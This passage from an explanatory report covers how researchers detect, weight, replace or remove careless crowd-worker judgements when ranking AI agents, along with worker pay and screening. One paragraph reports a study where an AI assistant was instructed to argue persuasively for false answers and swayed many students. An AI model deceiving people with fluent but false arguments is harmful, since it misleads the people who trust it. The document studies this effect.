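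Thomas and colleagues also found that early judgements influenced later ones, an effect called anchoring. Judges who labelled the first page of a session "bad" were 9% more likely than usual to use that label again, and those who began with "perfect" were 47% more likely to repeat it. The effect faded after about ten labels. These judges had passed a test, were regularly audited and earned an hourly wage, so they had little reason to rush.

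The same judges showed signs of fatigue. Their scores rose by about one point out of 100 per hour of work and became more alike, while they spent less time on each label. Thomas and colleagues think tired judges found it easier to assume that a page was adequate than to check it. Someone looking only at judging times could not tell this apart from the increase in speed that comes with practice.

Anchoring and fatigue probably affect side-by-side comparisons less than scores given to one agent at a time, because a worker in a generous mood is generous to both agents in a comparison. Separate scores are especially vulnerable if workers score the agents at different times of day. Average scores for Bing ranged from 3.8 points below the mean in the hours after midnight to 2.7 above it during the day.

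A chatbot can also argue for its own answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether careful people resist a confident argument for something false. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability. In the third of four experiments, the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, consulted outside sources or averaged less than five seconds per question. An AI assistant then gave advice on five of the questions. On the last of these five, it always argued against a correct answer that the students had been, on average, 95% sure of.

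Among students who never learned the right answers, 48% switched to the wrong answer after talking with an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. When the assistant had been right in those conversations, 38% switched, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 16–19% switched when given a hint without an argument. Showing students the right answer after each conversation reduced the share who followed an assistant that had always been wrong to 21%.

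The 48% suggests that a fluent argument can mislead many people who pass attention checks and meet minimum times. It is not an estimate of how often evaluators go wrong, because the researchers had told the assistant to persuade by any means, including false information, and the students were answering questions rather than comparing agents.

Milder versions of the problem occur in ordinary evaluation. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessing chatbot answers were more satisfied with those that had depth and long lists of references, even when the credibility was doubtful. But *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that confidence can fail to persuade. When an inaccurate AI model accused people of lying, participants generally moved further from its verdict as its stated confidence rose.

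Paying for more effort may not help. In *Bias in the Loop*, offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors in its suggestions than sceptics did. Training could be more useful. For example, workers could practise on pairs in which the more confident answer is wrong, then read an explanation of why.

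Different groups of workers also share different habits. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts had judged each comparison between AI models. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the crowd workers and experts chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups' judgements ranked the six models in the same order, but Jha calculates that a similar change of judges would move at least one model in 86% of rankings with ten models spread evenly over the same range. This matters for removal because a rule that mostly excludes one kind of worker also changes who is judging.

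### How removing fast judgements can bias a ranking

A minimum time affects judgements of clear pairs and judgements by experienced workers most. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) summarises psychological evidence, consistent with the drift-diffusion model, that people tend to choose quickly when their preference is clear. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) followed MTurk workers who checked statements about images. With practice, the workers became about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per statement to 3.4, and stayed just as accurate.

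Suppose agent A is clearly better than B in 40% of their matches. Workers judge those in about a minute and choose A 95% of the time. The other 60% are close, and workers take three minutes to judge them and split evenly. A's true win rate is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 68%. If the researcher removes every judgement under 90 seconds, only the close matches remain and A's win rate falls to 50%. Removing only half of the fast judgements gives 61%. Every worker in this example was careful, but the filter distorted the win rate more than a moderate number of random answers would have.

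*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats a faster choice as a stronger preference, so a 40-second vote that a filter would delete counts for more. It compares times only within similar groups, such as judgements by the same worker, because people differ in speed. On artificial data with simulated times, the method needed 61–83% as many comparisons as the standard one to do equally well. That test included no careless workers, so it can't show whether a fast vote on a crowd platform reflects a strong preference or carelessness, and the answer can differ between workers.

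A time cutoff set for one type of judgement should not be used for another. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two outputs and 4.73 minutes to score them against a list of criteria. Comparing was faster than scoring and also better for identifying the higher-quality output.

### Removing, weighting, replacing or asking

Removing judgements that look careless is simple but wasteful, and small details of the rule matter. *PlaylistEval* made 10% of its items attention checks and discarded all the ratings of any worker who failed. If one mistake is enough to fail, workers who rate more items are more likely to be removed, because they see more checks. A careful worker who gets each check right 97% of the time has a 9% chance of failing at least one of three checks, and a 26% chance of failing at least one of ten. A pass mark based on the share of correct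 answers avoids this.

Giving suspicious judgements less weight keeps some of their information, but it does not avoid the bias against clear pairs. In the example of A and B, counting each fast judgement as half a vote gives A 61%, the same as deleting half of them. Weights work better when they come from a worker's record on gold items. If workers err independently and are equally accurate whichever agent is better, the best weight for a vote between two options is ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the worker's accuracy. A worker with 80% accuracy gets a weight of 1.39, one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets zero.

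Replacing a fast judgement with a new one of the same pair costs more than dropping it, but keeps the clear pairs in the data. If the researcher replaces each fast judgement of A and B and keeps the replacement however quick it is, A's expected win rate is 68% again. The choice of which judgements to replace must not depend on their results, or the researcher will end up repeating only the unwelcome ones.

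New judgements can also reveal a problem with a whole batch. Thomas and colleagues once saw a Bing score drop by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight, when daily changes were usually about 0.1. They knew of no change to the search engine, and a second set of labels brought the score back to normal. They suspect that some judges were tired or hungry because a major religious festival had begun in several of the judges' countries, so removing individual workers would not have been a sensible response.

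Asking workers about their doubtful judgements takes little effort when there are only a few, but the extra work should not depend on which answer the worker gave. In *Bias in the Loop*, half of the workers had to supply the correct value whenever they reported an error, and they reported fewer errors than the other half. If a Minecraft form asked for more detail only after a vote of "left" or "right", workers would soon learn to vote "draw" to avoid the extra work.

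### Choosing workers beforehand

Selecting workers in advance makes sense if good workers stay good. Hata and colleagues found that they do, in nine million annotations collected over several months. Among people who wrote at least 100 sets of questions and answers about images, average accuracy was 88.4% at the start and 87.5% at the end. A worker's average accuracy over the first five tasks predicted their accuracy over the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when assuming that everyone was average.

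This does not contradict the fatigue seen at Bing. Hata and colleagues measured accuracy over a worker's whole time on a task, not score changes within a session. They also treated the majority answer among other workers as correct, so they could not have detected errors that most workers shared. Their prediction test covered only people who stayed for at least 200 tasks.

Each of the "five tasks" contained 14 questions and answers, so together they give much more evidence about a worker than five Minecraft comparisons would. Five comparisons can still exclude most careless workers if the right answers are obvious. If careful workers judge 97% of such pairs correctly and careless ones 50%, as assumed earlier, requiring four correct out of five admits 99% of the careful workers and 19% of the careless ones. Requiring all five admits 86% of the careful workers and 3% of the careless ones. At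 BASALT's rate of $3.75 per judgement, five pairs cost $18.75 per candidate.

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) screened MTurk workers much more strictly before asking them to judge summaries. In the first step, 200 workers studied the instructions and rated three summaries on six criteria. Sixty-two failed an attention check, and only 26 made at most one mistake. The second step was a batch of ten longer tasks, which 12 workers finished.

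Eight of those 12 went on to complete the real job, and their agreement was 0.534 (Krippendorff's alpha). Agreement among 276 unscreened workers was 0.080. The researchers then tried keeping only the unscreened workers who had taken long enough to read the texts and had finished at least three tasks. This left 25 people and hardly changed agreement. A statistical filter that estimated each worker's reliability from their answers worked better. It kept a fifth of the workers, whose agreement was 0.380.

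However, high agreement did not guarantee correct answers. On a sample of 50 questions, the screened workers' scores correlated at only 0.03 with experts' scores, though the margin of error was so wide that the true correlation could be strongly positive or negative. Screening by agreement can select people who share a mistake, so the entry test should include hard items that trusted judges have agreed on.

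### A procedure for removing judgements

The researcher should write the rule for handling careless-looking judgements before seeing which agent is winning. The rule should name the signs, the cut-offs and what happens to a flagged judgement. A small pilot can supply realistic cut-offs. Jha did this for the comparison of crowd and expert rankings, writing down in advance what result would end the analysis and ruling out trying more models to get a different result.

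Removing a judgement should require two independent signs of carelessness, such as a very short time and a justification that fits neither video. To see why independence matters, suppose we add a second sign to the earlier example, in which 150 of 1,000 judgements were careless and a time limit flagged 60% of the careless ones and 10% of the rest. The second sign flags 50% of the careless ones and 5% of the rest.

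| Rule | Careless judgements removed | Careful judgements removed | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 0 | 75.5% |
| Time limit alone | 90 | 85 | 77.8% |
| Both signs, independent | 45 | 4 | 76.7% |
| Both signs, overlapping among careful workers | 45 | 43 | 76.5% |

When the signs are independent, more than nine in ten of the removed judgements are careless. However, accuracy improves less, because half of the careless judgements that the time limit caught now stay in. In the last row, half of the fast but careful judgements also show the second sign, so the rule is no more reliable than the time limit alone. Short times and short justifications often occur together in careful judgements, because an obvious failure takes little time to see and few words to describe. Either sign is better combined with a failed gold item.

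Zhang and colleagues had two good reasons to suspect one of their 12 selected workers, who disagreed with nearly everyone and had submitted most tasks faster than a person could read the article. Without that worker, agreement rose from 0.396 to 0.454. Some of the rise is automatic, because removing a worker who disagrees with the others raises agreement, but the worker's speed is a reason for the removal that does not depend on the disagreement.

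The report should then give the ranking with and without the removed judgements, and how many each agent lost, because removing even a few can change the result. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena could change which model came first. The study searched for the most influential votes, so a removal rule that ignores the outcome would rarely have such an effect. Its method checks some 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer, so it is a practical way to check whether first place depends on a few judgements that someone should look at again.

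If the two rankings differ, the researcher should report that the order of the affected agents is uncertain, rather than choose the ranking that looks more plausible. Publishing the judgements with their times, texts, flags and an anonymous number for each worker lets others try a different rule for handling careless-looking judgements. BASALT's organisers released most of this. Jha had to leave out one well-known dataset because it contained only combined scores, with no record of who gave them.

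### Pay, rejection and what to tell workers

Workers lose money if a researcher refuses to pay for a judgement, but not if the researcher only leaves it out of the analysis. If a researcher rejected all 175 judgements flagged by the time limit at $3.75 each, careful workers would lose about $319 of the $656 withheld. Rejections can also make workers ineligible for later tasks. If a worker has had 995 of 1,000 tasks accepted, ten more rejections would lower their acceptance rate from 99.5% to 98.5%, below the 99% that BASALT required.

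Researchers often penalise workers on evidence of this kind. Of the 44 respondents to Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model-written answers, 25 excluded them from their data, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld pay. Velutharambath and colleagues object to penalties based on unreliable signals. It is fairer to pay for all work by default and to reject it only when there is clear evidence, such as the same irrelevant text pasted into every form, and the worker has had a chance to reply.

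Hata and colleagues used a lenient rule in an experiment with 1,134 workers. They based acceptance on a worker's last 30 gold items, so one mistake seldom mattered. Workers below the pass mark were still paid for any task in which they answered all the gold items correctly, and they could raise their score above the mark again.

Screening can also leave workers underpaid. Zhang and colleagues rejected nobody's work, but they paid $1 for the first step, or $2 an hour according to their table. Of the 200 people who took that step, 174 went no further. A long entry test should pay the same hourly rate as the job.

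Telling workers about a standard may affect who stays more than how accurately they work. Hata and colleagues set the pass mark at either 70% or 96% and showed it to only some workers. Average accuracy was 93–95% in all four groups, but of the 267 workers who could see the 96% mark, 200 stopped after their rating fell below it.

Time and length are easy to fake, unlike the right answers that pass mark depended on. A worker who knows about a two-minute minimum can leave the page open, and one who knows that length counts can pad the text, as the caption writers did when they expected an AI grader. Both signals would then look better while the judgements stayed the same. Keeping all recording secret would be unfair, but workers don't need to know the exact cut-offs. The form can include a note that time and text are recorded, that neither affects pay, and that a useful reason mentions something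 specific in the videos.
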